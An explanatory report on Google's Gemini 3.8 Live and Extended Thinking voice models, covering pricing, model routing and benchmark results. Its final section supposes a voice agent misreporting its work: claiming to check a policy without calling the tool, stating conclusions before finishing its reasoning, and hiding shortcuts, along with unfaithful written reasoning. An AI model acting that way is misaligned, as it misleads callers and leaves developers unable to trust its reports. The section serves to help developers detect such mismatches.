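Even at the same rates as Gemini 3.8 Live, Extended Thinking would cost more per call because it generates more tokens. Google very likely charges for its thinking tokens as output, as *Gemini Developer API pricing* says it does for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Gemini 3.5 Live Translate and two text models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon.

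Thinking can cost more than speaking. The answer to the traveller's question about the four o'clock meeting takes 2.5 seconds to say, or about 63 audio tokens, which cost $0.00075. The 500 thinking tokens used to produce it cost $0.00225 at the text rate, three times as much. Google doesn't specify in its price list whether thinking tokens count as text or audio. They probably count as text, but at the audio rate they would cost eight times as much as the spoken answer.

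For developers who want to save money, choosing a lower thinking level is safer than limiting the length of the output. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation, Google clarified in September that its limit on output tokens covers both thinking tokens and visible output. The model stops when it reaches the limit, and Google still charges for the thinking tokens generated up to that point. If the same rule applies to the Live models, a developer who sets a tight limit could pay for the reasoning and never get the answer.

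### The cost of a five-minute call

The following estimate uses the March rates for both models and the text rate for thinking tokens. The other figures are illustrative:

- Each exchange between the user and the model takes 30 seconds, so a five-minute call has ten exchanges and a ten-minute call has twenty.
- The application streams the microphone the whole time, including while the model talks.
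- Gemini 3.8 Live speaks for 15 seconds per exchange and generates 100 thinking tokens.
- Extended Thinking speaks for 20 seconds, because it also gives acknowledgements and progress reports, and generates 500 thinking tokens.

| Cost in US cents | Gemini 3.8 Live | Extended Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone audio, five minutes | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Speech from the model | 4.50 | 6.00 |
| Thinking tokens | 0.45 | 2.25 |
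| Total, five-minute call | 7.20 | 10.50 |
| Total, ten-minute call | 14.40 | 21.00 |

Extended Thinking costs 46% more in this example. Slightly more than half of the difference comes from the thinking tokens. The rest comes from the extra speech the model produces while it reasons, a cost that a model reasoning silently would avoid.

The estimate depends heavily on how much the model thinks. If it used 2,000 thinking tokens per exchange instead of 500, the five-minute call would cost 17.25 cents, more than twice as much as on Gemini 3.8 Live. Video adds about one cent to a five-minute call.

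Google also charges for searches. Its price list includes 5,000 free Google searches a month, shared across all Gemini 3 and newer models. After that, searches cost $14 per 1,000, or 1.4 cents each, which is about the price of a minute of conversation with Gemini 3.8 Live. Google warns that a single request may lead to several searches, so searching could cost more than reasoning when the model researches a question thoroughly.

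### Why long calls may cost far more

These totals count every token once. But a language model needs the earlier conversation to understand each new remark, and companies commonly charge for that history as input every time the model responds. In the thread *Live API pricing* on Google's developer forum, a developer called IKGN asked whether the Live API charges for earlier audio this way and what a 15-minute conversation would cost. The person who replied asked which model IKGN meant.

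Developers should budget for the possibility, because it changes the costs dramatically. Suppose each exchange adds *t* tokens to the history. The second exchange then includes *t* old tokens, the third 2*t*, the fourth 3*t*, and so on. After *n* exchanges, the developer has paid for

*t* × *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

old tokens. In the example, Gemini 3.8 Live adds 750 tokens of microphone audio and 375 of its own speech per exchange, so *t* is 1,125. Ten exchanges include 50,625 old tokens in total, which cost 15.2 cents at the rate for audio input. Twenty exchanges include 213,750, which cost 64.1 cents. Doubling the length of the call more than quadruples this part of the bill.

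| Total cost in US cents | Gemini 3.8 Live | Extended Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes, each token charged once | 7.2 | 10.5 |
| Ten minutes, each token charged once | 14.4 | 21.0 |
| Five minutes, history charged again | 22.4 | 27.4 |
| Ten minutes, history charged again | 78.5 | 92.3 |

If Google charges for the history again, the length of the call affects the cost much more than the choice of model does. A ten-minute call on the cheaper model would cost nearly three times as much as a five-minute call on Extended Thinking. The last two rows assume that thinking tokens are removed from the history once the model has answered. Keeping them would add about seven cents to the ten-minute call on Extended Thinking.

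Extended Thinking might also increase this cost faster because it can take several turns to answer one request. If Google charges for the history at every turn the model takes, a hard request with one progress report could incur that charge three times. After five minutes of conversation, the history in the example is 12,500 tokens, so each additional turn would cost 3.75 cents. By comparison, the speech in a three-second progress report costs less than a tenth of a cent.

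For text models, Google reduces this problem with caching, which means it stores text the model has already processed and charges less to reuse it. Gemini 4 Carbon's input costs $4.00 per million tokens, or $0.20 from the cache. Google's page for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live lists caching as unsupported. If the 3.8 models offered caching at a similar discount, the 64.1 cents for old tokens would fall to about three cents.

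Developers can shorten the history themselves. Google recommends replacing a long conversation with a single summary message. In the ten-minute call, the application could start a new session after five minutes and open it with a 200-token text summary. The total for Gemini 3.8 Live would fall from 78.5 cents to about 45 cents, not counting the cost of writing the summary. But the model would no longer have the user's own words or tone of voice from the first half.

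A developer can find out which rule applies from the token counts the server reports during a session. If a short remark late in a call adds thousands of input tokens to the total, the count includes the history.

### When the extra reasoning is worth the money

For most businesses, a few cents per call is a poor reason to reject Extended Thinking. In the example without repeated charges, it costs 0.33 cents more per exchange. If a wrong answer sends the caller to a human agent at a cost of $5, Extended Thinking would pay for itself by preventing one such error in about 1,500 exchanges. If Google charges repeatedly for the history, the model would have to prevent one error in about 700 exchanges on ten-minute calls.

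Extended Thinking correctly answers about six more of every hundred Big Bench Audio puzzles than Gemini 3.8 Live does, so it would easily meet this threshold on them. But few callers ask puzzles, and if someone wants to know when a shop closes, both models will probably give the right answer and the extra reasoning won't help.

The stronger candidates for Extended Thinking are requests in which several facts limit each other. Examples include:

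- planning a trip around a meeting, a budget and a connecting train
- finding a fault in a machine from a series of symptoms
- comparing two insurance policies for a particular family
- turning a drawing and spoken corrections into working code

Gemini 3.8 Live suits order tracking, questions about opening hours, simple bookings and smart-home commands. It may also be better for some difficult tasks that involve risky actions, such as payments, because it supports synchronous tool calls.

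### Routing calls between the two

A developer chooses the model when the application opens a connection, so the easiest way to use both is to sort calls before they begin. A travel company could send callers who press "change a booking" to Gemini 3.8 Live and those who press "plan a trip" to Extended Thinking. This fails when a simple call becomes complicated, such as when a customer asks about baggage and then wants to reroute a family of five.

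The application can handle such a call by switching models partway through:

1. It starts every call on Gemini 3.8 Live and gives the model a tool for handing over complex planning requests.
2. When the customer makes such a request, the model calls the tool and includes a short description of the problem.
3. The application opens a session with Extended Thinking, using the same voice, and sends it the description and a summary of the call.
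4. It connects the customer's microphone to the new session and closes the old one.
5. Once the plan is finished, it can hand the call back in the same way.

Google's interface supports this switch by letting the application request transcripts of both sides of the conversation and send text from the user and the model into a new session. However, the first model has to identify which requests are hard. If it treats a hard request as one it can handle, it will answer badly and never call the tool. A developer could add fixed rules, such as switching whenever a request includes more than two dates or destinations.

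A developer can also use Gemini 3.8 Live for the whole conversation and have it query a text model through an asynchronous tool call. This resembles the Talker-Reasoner design, with the developer controlling both parts, and it keeps the setting for when the model speaks a result. The reasoning may cost more, though. On Gemini 4 Neon, 2,000 thinking tokens cost three cents, compared with 0.9 cents at the text rate assumed for Extended Thinking. The voice model also receives only what the tool returns, so it can't give detailed progress reports unless the developer's program supplies them.

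### Gemini 4 Live

Google replaced the standard model after less than three months. In *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*, Li and Crew (2026) announced Gemini 4 Live on 2 December 2026, with more than 2,000 voices and a feature called proactive video. In *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times*, McNeal (2026) describes it as the successor to Gemini 3.8 Live.

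The main improvement in Gemini 4 Live is speed. The delay before the first sound fell from over one second to 0.39 seconds, according to AlternativeTo's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live with faster voice, translation, and visual capabilities* (2026). Levytam's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Live With Faster Voice Responses and Live Translation* (2026) notes that the 0.39-second figure comes from Google's own tests. It is about a third of the 1.18 seconds that Artificial Analysis measured for Gemini 3.8 Live, but it probably leaves out at least part of the server's wait for silence.

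The price has apparently stayed the same. TestingCatalog's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (2026) reports that the model launched at "unchanged Gemini 3.8 Live rates". Press reports put the price at about $0.023 a minute, with $0.005 for input and $0.018 for output. That is the price of a minute in which the microphone is on and the model talks the whole time, so an ordinary conversation should cost less per minute, unless Google charges again for the conversation history.

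Gemini 4 Live does not seem to have a separate extended-thinking version. TrustList reports that Google's Gemini 4 Audio family contains only Gemini 4 Live and the translation model. According to AlternativeTo, Gemini 4 Live itself has adjustable thinking levels for complex reasoning. Google may have merged the two September models into one. Developers would then not have to route calls between them, provided the new model also reasons in the background and reports its progress at its higher thinking levels. The 0.39 seconds may apply only to a low level.

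TrustList names the Gemini app and Search Live among the places where Gemini 4 Live is available. This supports the idea of a merger, because in September Extended Thinking powered the app's voice mode and Gemini 3.8 Live powered Search Live. The list does not include Gmail, Docs or Keep, where Extended Thinking may still be in use.

Google appears to have set no retirement date for either 3.8 model, but its record suggests that developers should prepare for one. It released the text model Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and deprecated it eight weeks later, on 8 October. Since then, it has redirected requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. However, Google still included Gemini 3.1 Flash Live in its comparison of Live models after that model's replacement arrived.

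An automatic redirect would be riskier for a voice agent than for a text program. An application built for Extended Thinking might hang up too early or book a flight twice if Google redirected it to a model with different rules for turns and tool calls. Developers who use Extended Thinking can reduce this risk by testing their applications with Gemini 4 Live before Google redirects them.

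## Test results on reasoning and completing tasks

Extended Thinking is harder to program than Gemini 3.8 Live and probably costs more per call, and the benefit of its extra reasoning depends heavily on the task. It correctly solves six more of every hundred spoken puzzles and completes more than twice as many simulated customer-service tasks. In short calls with real people, however, Gemini 3.8 Live completes more tasks.

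### What Google chose to publish

According to 凤凰网's *谷歌发布Gemini 3.8 Live与Extended Thinking实时对话模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Google said at launch that Extended Thinking scored 97.7% on Big Bench Audio, 68.6% on τ-Voice, 35.1% on τ-Voice-banking and 82.6 on Artificial Analysis' Speech to Speech Index. Google also said Gemini 3.8 Live ranked second in the Speech Agent Arena, and it praised both models' results on EVA-Bench, a test from the software company ServiceNow.

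The report includes no Arena rank for Extended Thinking and no τ-Voice score for Gemini 3.8 Live. Artificial Analysis measured both, and neither result is favorable. Its December 2026 figures allow a direct comparison, with Extended Thinking set to the high thinking level. The banking score comes from Google's launch.

| Test | Extended Thinking | Gemini 3.8 Live |
|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio, correct answers | 97.7% | 91.7% |
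| τ-Voice, tasks completed | 68.6% | 30.1% |
| τ-Voice-banking, tasks completed | 35.1% | – |
| Speech Agent Arena, tasks completed | 86.0% | 94.6% |
| Speech Agent Arena, preference rating | 927 | 1063 |
| Full Duplex Bench, conversational behaviour | 91.9% | 96.1% |
| Speech to Speech Index | 79.1 | 76.0 |

Artificial Analysis ran all of these tests itself, except possibly the banking test. It may have run that one too, because it has a version with 97 tasks, and the banking score of 35.1% matches 34 successes out of 97. Google does not appear to have published a banking score for Gemini 3.8 Live.

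Google used three tests for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live in March. The reported scores for the new models don't include two of them, ComplexFuncBench Audio and Audio MultiChallenge, so those two tests can't be used to measure how much the models improved.

### Spoken reasoning questions

Artificial Analysis created Big Bench Audio from Big Bench Hard, a demanding written test of reasoning (*Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio*, 2024). In one question, Leda tells the truth, Alexis says Leda lies, and Sal says Alexis lies. Phoebe then says Sal tells the truth, and Gwenn says Phoebe tells the truth. The model has to determine whether Gwenn tells the truth. She does, but the model must get every step right to establish that.

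The model receives each question as audio and answers aloud. A second AI model, given the question and the official answer, marks the reply as right or wrong. Unanswered questions count as wrong. The score is the share of the 1,000 questions answered correctly.

Three of the four types of question have only two possible answers, so a model that guessed at random would score about 38%. Gemini 3.8 Live gets 83 questions wrong. Extended Thinking, which is more expensive, gets 23 wrong, almost three-quarters fewer, although the two scores differ by only six percentage points.

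The test has become too easy to reliably show which of the best models is better. Nine of the 45 models on Artificial Analysis' December list beat Extended Thinking, and the leader, Ant Group's Ming-3.0-audio-flash, scores 99.8%. The test has 1,000 questions, which gives a score near 98% a margin of error of almost one point, and chance could explain many of the differences among the top scores.

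### Customer-service tasks by voice

τ-Voice tests whether a voice agent can solve a customer's problem. Its developer is Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, describe 278 tasks, of which 114 involve a shop, 114 a telephone company and 50 an airline. The tested model plays the service agent, with a set of tools and the company's policies. A language model plays the customer and speaks through a synthetic voice.

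In one call, the customer wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address. The agent has to identify the customer, find the order, check that the policy allows the exchange and submit the right changes. After the call, the test software compares the company's database with the state it should be in. An agent that exchanged the puzzle but left the old address would fail the whole task. The software also checks whether the agent gave the customer the required information.

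The score is the share of tasks that the agent completes on a single attempt, averaged over several trials. Extended Thinking scores 68.6%, compared with 30.1% for Gemini 3.8 Live, but still fails almost one task in three.

That is by far the largest difference between the two models on any published test, but extra thinking may not explain all of it. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live again provides a cleaner comparison. Raising its thinking level from minimal to high increased its τ-Voice score from 26.2% to 37.7%, a gain of 11.5 points. The two 3.8 models differ by 38.5 points, but they also handle tool calls differently, and Google may have trained them differently.

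Gemini 3.8 Live scored 30.1% on τ-Voice, lower than the 37.7% that Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored at the high thinking level. Google advises developers to move from the older model to Gemini 3.8 Live, but Extended Thinking would be the better replacement for long service tasks with strict policies.

OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 scores 74.5%, higher than either Gemini model, when it uses the model Astra for reasoning. However, Artificial Analysis tested it under slightly different conditions, giving it extra instructions to hand reasoning and tool calls to Astra and running the simulated customer in real time. Sierra recommends these settings for GPT-Live. OpenAI therefore sells a product that splits talking and reasoning between two models, as in Google DeepMind's Talker-Reasoner paper.

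### Why voice agents do worse than text agents

τ-Voice uses the same tasks, tools and scoring as an earlier text test from Sierra, so researchers can measure how much an agent loses when it has to speak. Ray and colleagues compared GPT-5, a text model with reasoning, with three voice models that Google, OpenAI and xAI had released between December 2025 and February 2026. They ran the voice tests under two conditions. In the clean condition, customers had American accents, and there was no background noise or interruption. The realistic condition added other accents, street or indoor noise, coughs, interruptions, muffled speech and brief gaps in the sound. Both conditions used telephone-quality audio.

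| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, text with reasoning | 85% |
| Voice agents, clean audio | 31–51% |
| Voice agents, realistic audio | 26–38% |

Even in the clean condition, the voice agents completed at least 34 percentage points fewer tasks, so noise did not cause most of the loss. Google's model lost the least in the realistic condition, at 17% of its clean score, while the others lost between 24% and 28%. Accents lowered scores the most overall, but Google's model was hardly affected by them, while xAI's lost 38% of its clean score.

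The researchers then reviewed 91 failed calls by hand to check whether the simulated customer had caused the failure. The agent had caused it in 79% to 90% of them. If the same proportions applied to Extended Thinking's failures, problems with the test would account for between three and seven of the 31 points it lost.

According to Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, a later article on the benchmark, two reviewers classified failures from two groups of tasks: those that text agents had completed but voice agents had failed in clean audio, and those that voice agents had failed only in realistic audio. For each call, they recorded the first critical error and its source.

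The first error matters because later steps may depend on it. In an example from the paper, the agent mishears a customer's name, so it cannot verify the customer's identity. To recover, it has to ask for the spelling, write down each letter correctly and try again. All the agents had instructions to ask for names and email addresses letter by letter, but they could still mix up information from different turns.

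Some errors have nothing to do with reasoning. In the jigsaw call, which an older Gemini model handled, the customer cut in with "Jigsaw first." The agent stopped talking and then did not respond for five seconds. Later, the customer said "Give me a moment" to someone else, and the agent replied. The agent also interrupted the customer five times in three minutes. A model with poor turn detection could make these mistakes no matter how many thinking tokens it used.

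Still, reasoning seems to help a great deal. According to Sierra, the best voice score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. The largest increase, 29 points, came with xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, which reasons explicitly. Sierra had seen a similar jump when text models began to reason. GPT-4.1, a strong text model without reasoning, scores only 54% on the same tasks.

These figures are hard to compare with Google's, because different organisations can get very different results from the same test. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 52.1% for Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, almost 15 points less than Sierra's 67%. Extended Thinking's 68.6% also comes from Artificial Analysis, so its lead over the earlier Grok model is 16.5 points, rather than the 1.6 points found by comparing it with Sierra's result. For the same reason, the gap between 68.6% and the 85% text score is only a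 rough measure of how much worse models still perform in speech than in text.

### A bank with 698 documents

In the banking test, the model works for a fictional bank and has to look up the rules. According to Artificial Analysis, there are 698 documents about accounts, cards and payments. The model can search them by keyword or by meaning, or access them through a read-only command line. *τ-Knowledge*, the paper that introduced the test, argues that earlier tests examined such skills separately, while customers need agents to combine them over many turns.

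If a caller disputed a card fee, for example, the model would have to find the policy on that fee, notice any exceptions, check the caller's account and choose the right action. If it overlooked a policy document, an otherwise sensible action could be wrong. As in τ-Voice, the final state of the database determines whether the model passes, except in nine tasks that are scored on the model's actions instead. A call can last up to 40 minutes.

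A score of 35.1% means Extended Thinking would leave almost two out of three of these callers with a problem unsolved or solved wrongly. If the score comes from a single run of 97 tasks, as Artificial Analysis' rules specify, its 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 45%.

Text models also struggle with the banking tasks. In Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*, the best one, Qwen3.8 Max, completes 51.3% of tasks, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7%. That is about 34 points below the 85% that text agents reach on the ordinary service tasks. Extended Thinking drops by almost the same amount, from 68.6% to 35.1%. The extra difficulty therefore seems to come from the documents and rules rather than from having to talk. This comparison is rough because the 85% comes from older text models.

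### From 97.7% to 35.1%

The model scored much higher on Big Bench Audio (97.7%) than on the banking test (35.1%) because the tests require different things. Each Big Bench Audio question contains all the information needed to answer it, and the model gives a single answer without calling tools or following a company policy. In the banking test, the model has to find out which facts matter and then get a long series of searches, questions and actions right.

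Small error rates add up quickly over such a series. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the task needs *n* steps, the chance of completing it is

*p*ⁿ.

With a 95% success rate per step and 20 steps, this gives

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36,

so an agent that is right 19 times out of 20 completes only about 36% of its tasks.

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
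|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

The 36% figure is close to the banking score only by coincidence, because the tasks vary in length and nobody has published the success rate per step. But the table shows how a modest improvement in reasoning can greatly improve results on long tasks. If every τ-Voice task had 20 steps, Gemini 3.8 Live's score of 30.1% would correspond to a success rate of 94.2% per step, and Extended Thinking's 68.6% to 98.1%. A gain of about four percentage points per step would therefore more than double the number of completed tasks.

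Real calls don't follow the formula exactly. An agent can improve its chances by correcting a mistake, for instance by asking the customer to spell a name again, but an undetected mistake can spoil several later steps.

Results for other models confirm that answering questions and completing tasks are separate abilities, so a Big Bench Audio score is a poor basis for choosing a model for a service line. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at the high thinking level answers 96.6% of the Big Bench Audio questions correctly, about one percentage point less than Extended Thinking, but completes 37.7% of the τ-Voice tasks. GPT-Live-1 with Astra answers 90.1% of the questions correctly, less than Gemini 3.8 Live, but completes 74.5% of the tasks.

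A company also needs an agent that succeeds every time, and an average success rate doesn't measure this. *DuplexWorld* (2026), another benchmark for voice agents, uses a stricter measure called Pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If Extended Thinking had a 68.6% chance on every τ-Voice task, its Pass^3 would be

0.686³ ≈ 0.32.

If it always solved the same tasks and failed the others, its Pass^3 would remain 68.6%. The true figure must lie between the two.

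### Calls with real people

By November, paid participants in the Speech Agent Arena had ranked Gemini 3.8 Live second, with a rating of 1074, according to Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*. The older Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at minimal thinking was first, with 1089. In December, Gemini 3.8 Live tied for second with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at high thinking, while Extended Thinking ranked 20th of 25.

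Artificial Analysis also measures how often a model completes the task in the 15 scenarios that require tools, such as booking a dental check-up for Tuesday at 9:30 or ordering two different pizzas and a side dish for less than $45. An AI judge first removes conversations in which the participant strayed from the task. A second assessment then checks whether the model made the right final tool call with the right details. Missing tool calls, wrong details and actions that nobody requested count as failures.

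By this measure, Gemini 3.8 Live succeeds in 94.6% of calls, GPT-Live-1 with Astra in 88.3%, and Extended Thinking in 86.0%. Artificial Analysis's published margins for earlier models imply that it judged about 300 calls per model. If it did the same here, the 8.6-point difference between the two Gemini models is probably not due to chance.

These tasks may be short, which would explain why Extended Thinking has no advantage on them, but not why it does worse. Booking a dentist appointment may take only two steps, a lookup and a booking. A model that gets 97% of steps right would complete 94% of two-step tasks, so more reasoning can't improve the result much.

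Its background work might be part of the reason. A participant who hears "I'm booking that for you now" may hang up before the model has made the booking. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis warned in *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) that a conversation can sound as though the model has completed the action even when the final tool call failed. A model that runs tools in the background might also make the same booking twice, which would count as an unrequested action. Artificial Analysis has not published a breakdown of the failures, so neither explanation has been confirmed.

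Preference ratings are a poor guide to task completion. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at minimal thinking has the highest preference rating, but it fails to complete a quarter of its tasks. In Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, from before the Gemini launch, Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 had the best completion rate, 94.7%, but a preference rating of only 908. Artificial Analysis noticed that participants tended to prefer models that responded quickly and sounded natural. A participant who hears a model confidently confirm a dentist appointment may never learn that the booking failed.

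### What goes into the 82.6

The Speech to Speech Index combines the results on Big Bench Audio and τ-Voice with both results from the Arena, each with a weight of 25%. Before it can average them, Artificial Analysis has to convert the preference rating into a number between 0 and 100:

Arena Score = 100 ÷ (1 + 10^((800 − rating) ÷ 400)).

This is the percentage of people expected to prefer the model to one rated 800. Artificial Analysis fixes the rating it uses here when it first publishes a model's results, so later votes don't change the score.

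The November snapshot contains everything needed to reconstruct the index except the fixed Arena Scores, which follow from the totals.

| Component | Extended Thinking | Gemini 3.8 Live | Effect on the difference in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio | 97.7 | 91.7 | +1.5 |
| τ-Voice | 68.6 | 30.1 | +9.6 |
| Arena tasks completed | 89.1 | 93.2 | −1.0 |
| Arena Score | 75.0 | 83.0 | −2.0 |
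| Index | 82.6 | 74.5 | +8.1 |

Extended Thinking leads the index, but without the τ-Voice result the cheaper model would be slightly ahead. For a developer whose callers have simple requests, the Arena's completion rates are therefore a better guide than the index.

At launch, Extended Thinking had the highest index of any model, at 82.6. *Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI* (Blake, 2026) lists GPT-Live-1 with Astra just behind at 81.5. Blake's summary also gives 82.6 as the score for Gemini 3.8 Live, but only Extended Thinking received that score.

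Extended Thinking's 1.1-point lead depends on which tests the index includes. When Artificial Analysis introduced the index in June 2026, the score was an average of Big Bench Audio, τ-Voice and Full Duplex Bench, which tests whether a model waits during pauses, takes its turn, responds to interruptions and keeps talking when the user says "mm-hmm". In August, Artificial Analysis added the Arena and dropped Full Duplex Bench. Under the June formula, OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 with Astra would rank first with 86.5, ahead of Extended Thinking with 86.1.

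The change of formula also makes Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 look better than it should against Extended Thinking, which is about three points ahead when both are scored with the June formula. Enterprise DNA's *Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 Tops the Voice AI Benchmark* reports an index of 82.9 for the Grok model in July, but that score used the June formula, while Extended Thinking's 82.6 used a different one.

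### Rankings in December 2026

Extended Thinking led the index briefly, but was fourth by November and eighth by December. The table includes some of the models that have overtaken it, among them Google's Gemini 4 Live and the leader, Phonic's model.

| Model | Big Bench Audio | τ-Voice | Arena tasks completed | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1, high | 99.5% | 82.8% | 93.0% | 90.1 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 98.5% | 71.6% | 94.8% | 85.5 |
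| Gemini 4 Live, high | 98.3% | 75.0% | 90.8% | 84.7 |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra | 90.1% | 74.5% | 88.3% | 83.3 |
| Extended Thinking, high | 97.7% | 68.6% | 86.0% | 79.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 91.7% | 30.1% | 94.6% | 76.0 |

Extended Thinking handles long tasks but is worse at short ones. This tradeoff is avoidable, since Phonic 1.1 and Grok Voice 3.0 do well on both τ-Voice and the Arena. Gemini 4 Live beats Extended Thinking in every column of the table.

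New competitors explain only part of Extended Thinking's fall in the ranking, because its index also dropped from 82.6 to 79.1. Its Arena completion rate fell by about three points, which accounts for 0.8 points of that drop. Most of the rest probably comes from a new version of τ-Voice, which has 50 tasks for each of the three kinds of company and uses a different language model as the customer. Artificial Analysis warns that scores on the two versions aren't comparable. The December table seems to contain scores from the old version, since GPT-Realtime-2 has the same 39.8% as in June, and the index no longer matches the scores in the table.

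If the fixed Arena Scores are unchanged, the index implies that Extended Thinking completes about 58% of the new τ-Voice tasks and Gemini 3.8 Live about 35%. The gap would shrink from 38.5 points to about 23. The extra reasoning would still help with long tasks, but less than the launch figures suggest.

### Accuracy against conversational quality

In each call, EVA-Bench measures both whether the agent completes the task and how well it conducts the conversation. ServiceNow's *EVA-Bench Data 2.0* lists 50 scenarios for an airline, 80 for an IT help desk and 83 for a healthcare company's personnel department, with 121 tools in all. A program simulates the caller, and the system being tested acts as the agent. If the simulated caller makes a mistake, the software discards the conversation and generates a new one before scoring.

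In *EVA-Bench* (2026), ServiceNow's researchers tested 12 systems and scored each from 0 to 1 on accuracy and on experience. No system scored above 0.5 on both. Systems were also inconsistent. On accuracy, the median difference between how often a system succeeded at least once in several attempts and how often it succeeded every time was 0.44. Accents and background noise lowered some scores by up to 0.314 on average.

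Google claims that both new models push out the Pareto frontier on this test. On a chart of accuracy against experience, this frontier is the line connecting the systems that no other system beats on one score without doing worse on the other. According to Hugging Face's *A New Framework for Evaluating Voice Agents (EVA)*, ServiceNow's earlier study of 20 systems found a consistent trade-off between accuracy and experience, so moving the frontier is an achievement.

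The claim is also weaker than it sounds, because a model can be on the frontier with mediocre accuracy if its conversations are the best available, or with mediocre conversations if its accuracy is the best. The two Gemini models could have extended the frontier at opposite ends, with Extended Thinking more accurate and Gemini 3.8 Live more pleasant to talk to, which would fit their results on τ-Voice and in the Arena. 凤凰网 reports that the models balanced accuracy and conversational quality, but gives no scores for either. ServiceNow's paper can't provide them, because it appeared in May, four months before the models did. Without both scores for each model, the claim doesn't show that either has passed 0.5 on both measures.

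### Changing the request while the model works

None of the scores Google published separately measures the ability that distinguishes Extended Thinking, which is to keep a conversation going while it works. Some τ-Voice customers change their minds, but the final score doesn't show whether an agent failed at that moment or at another. An agent could also score well by reasoning in silence, since the score depends on the database and not on what the customer heard during the wait.

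*Joi-Bench-Task* (2026), a benchmark from November, tests this ability directly. A simulated user speaks to the agent while its tools are still running. The user may ask about progress, change which task comes first, withdraw a request or add another. In other scenarios, the user interrupts while the agent is announcing a result, either to pause it or to ask a question, and the agent has to resume where it stopped. To succeed, an agent must keep track of the work it has done and what it has told the user.

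## Whether the spoken report matches the hidden reasoning

An agent can keep track of its work correctly and still describe it wrongly. Someone who calls a voice agent built on Extended Thinking hears the acknowledgement, the progress reports and the answer, but none of the thinking tokens. When the model says "I'm checking the returns policy", the caller can't verify that it is. The developer can see more, but not the full reasoning.

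### What a developer can see

The Live API returns summaries of Extended Thinking's reasoning when the *includeThoughts* setting is on. In its general guide to thinking models, Google describes these summaries as condensed versions of the model's "raw thoughts", meaning its thinking tokens. The caller sees the summaries only if the application displays them.

Google's *Gemini thinking* gives more detail for the Interactions API, another Google programming interface. There, each step of reasoning comes with an encrypted record of the model's internal state and sometimes with a summary in text or images. The summary may be empty because of the developer's settings, because the model reasoned too little, or because the reasoning took a form that has no text summary, such as an internal representation of an image. If the Live API works the same way, the summary for a request about a drawing could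 leave out how the model interpreted the drawing.

The Live API guide explains how to turn on thought summaries, but not when they arrive during a conversation. If an application receives a summary before the matching speech, it could catch a false progress report before the user hears it. A summary that arrives after the answer only helps someone who reviews the call later. The length of a summary is also a poor measure of how much the model reasoned, because the thinking level controls the raw thoughts, not the summary.

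Developers can also log the tool calls and request a transcript of the speech, which may include words that an interrupted caller never heard. Each of these records covers a different part of the model's work:

| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript of the speech | The model's spoken words | Thinking, tool calls, tone of voice |
| Application's log of tool calls | Each request, its time and its result | Work the model does without tools |
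| *interaction_status* | Whether the session is in progress or idle | What the model is working on |
| Thought summary | A condensed account of the reasoning | Any step the summary drops |

A developer who wants to check a progress report should put all four on one timeline. The transcript alone is not enough, because a true report and a false one can use the same words.

### False checks, early conclusions and hidden shortcuts

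A caller asks a shop whether she can return headphones after opening the box. The model says "I'm checking the returns policy", but it never calls the policy tool and answers from its general knowledge of how shops work. The answer may be correct, but the caller believes it comes from the shop's rules.

The application's log would expose this, because it would contain no call to the policy tool. A vaguer phrase such as "Let me check" is harder to judge, because it could refer to a tool call, to reasoning or to nothing in particular. In its announcement of Gemini 4 Live, reproduced in Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes*, Google complains that smarter voice agents can leave callers listening to "repetitive fillers" while the agents look up an order or check a policy. A caller can't easily tell such a filler from a real report. But if *interaction_status* is idle after the model has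 promised to keep checking, it probably isn't doing so.

A statement can also become false after the model makes it. If an interruption cancels the policy lookup, the model might later treat the check as done, because "I'm checking the returns policy" stays in the session history.

A second kind of mismatch occurs when the model states a conclusion before it has finished reasoning, a risk that designers of speak-while-thinking models try to limit. For example, a man calls about a washing machine whose pump failed 14 months after he bought it. The model says "You're still within the two-year warranty", then reaches a clause that covers the pump for only 12 months. The statement matched the model's reasoning at the time, so a reviewer who compared the two at that moment would find nothing wrong. The reviewer has to check whether the final answer clearly withdraws the statement. "The repair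 will cost $120" doesn't do that, because the caller may think the warranty reduced the price.

Finally, the model may not mention a shortcut it took. If a caller asks for the cheapest of twelve hotels, with breakfast included, the model might look up only four and say, "The cheapest I found is the Harbour, at $140." This is true, but most callers would assume that the model had compared all twelve. The log would contain only four lookups. If the model had instead looked up all twelve room prices and assumed that breakfast costs $15 everywhere, the log would look complete. Only the thought summary could reveal the assumption, and only if it included that step.

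### Whether written reasoning reflects what a model does

Even if the speech always matched the thinking tokens, those tokens might not reflect what led to the model's answer or action. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it does reflect this. Written reasoning can be unfaithful because a model also computes internally as it produces each token, and it doesn't have to write all of that computation down.

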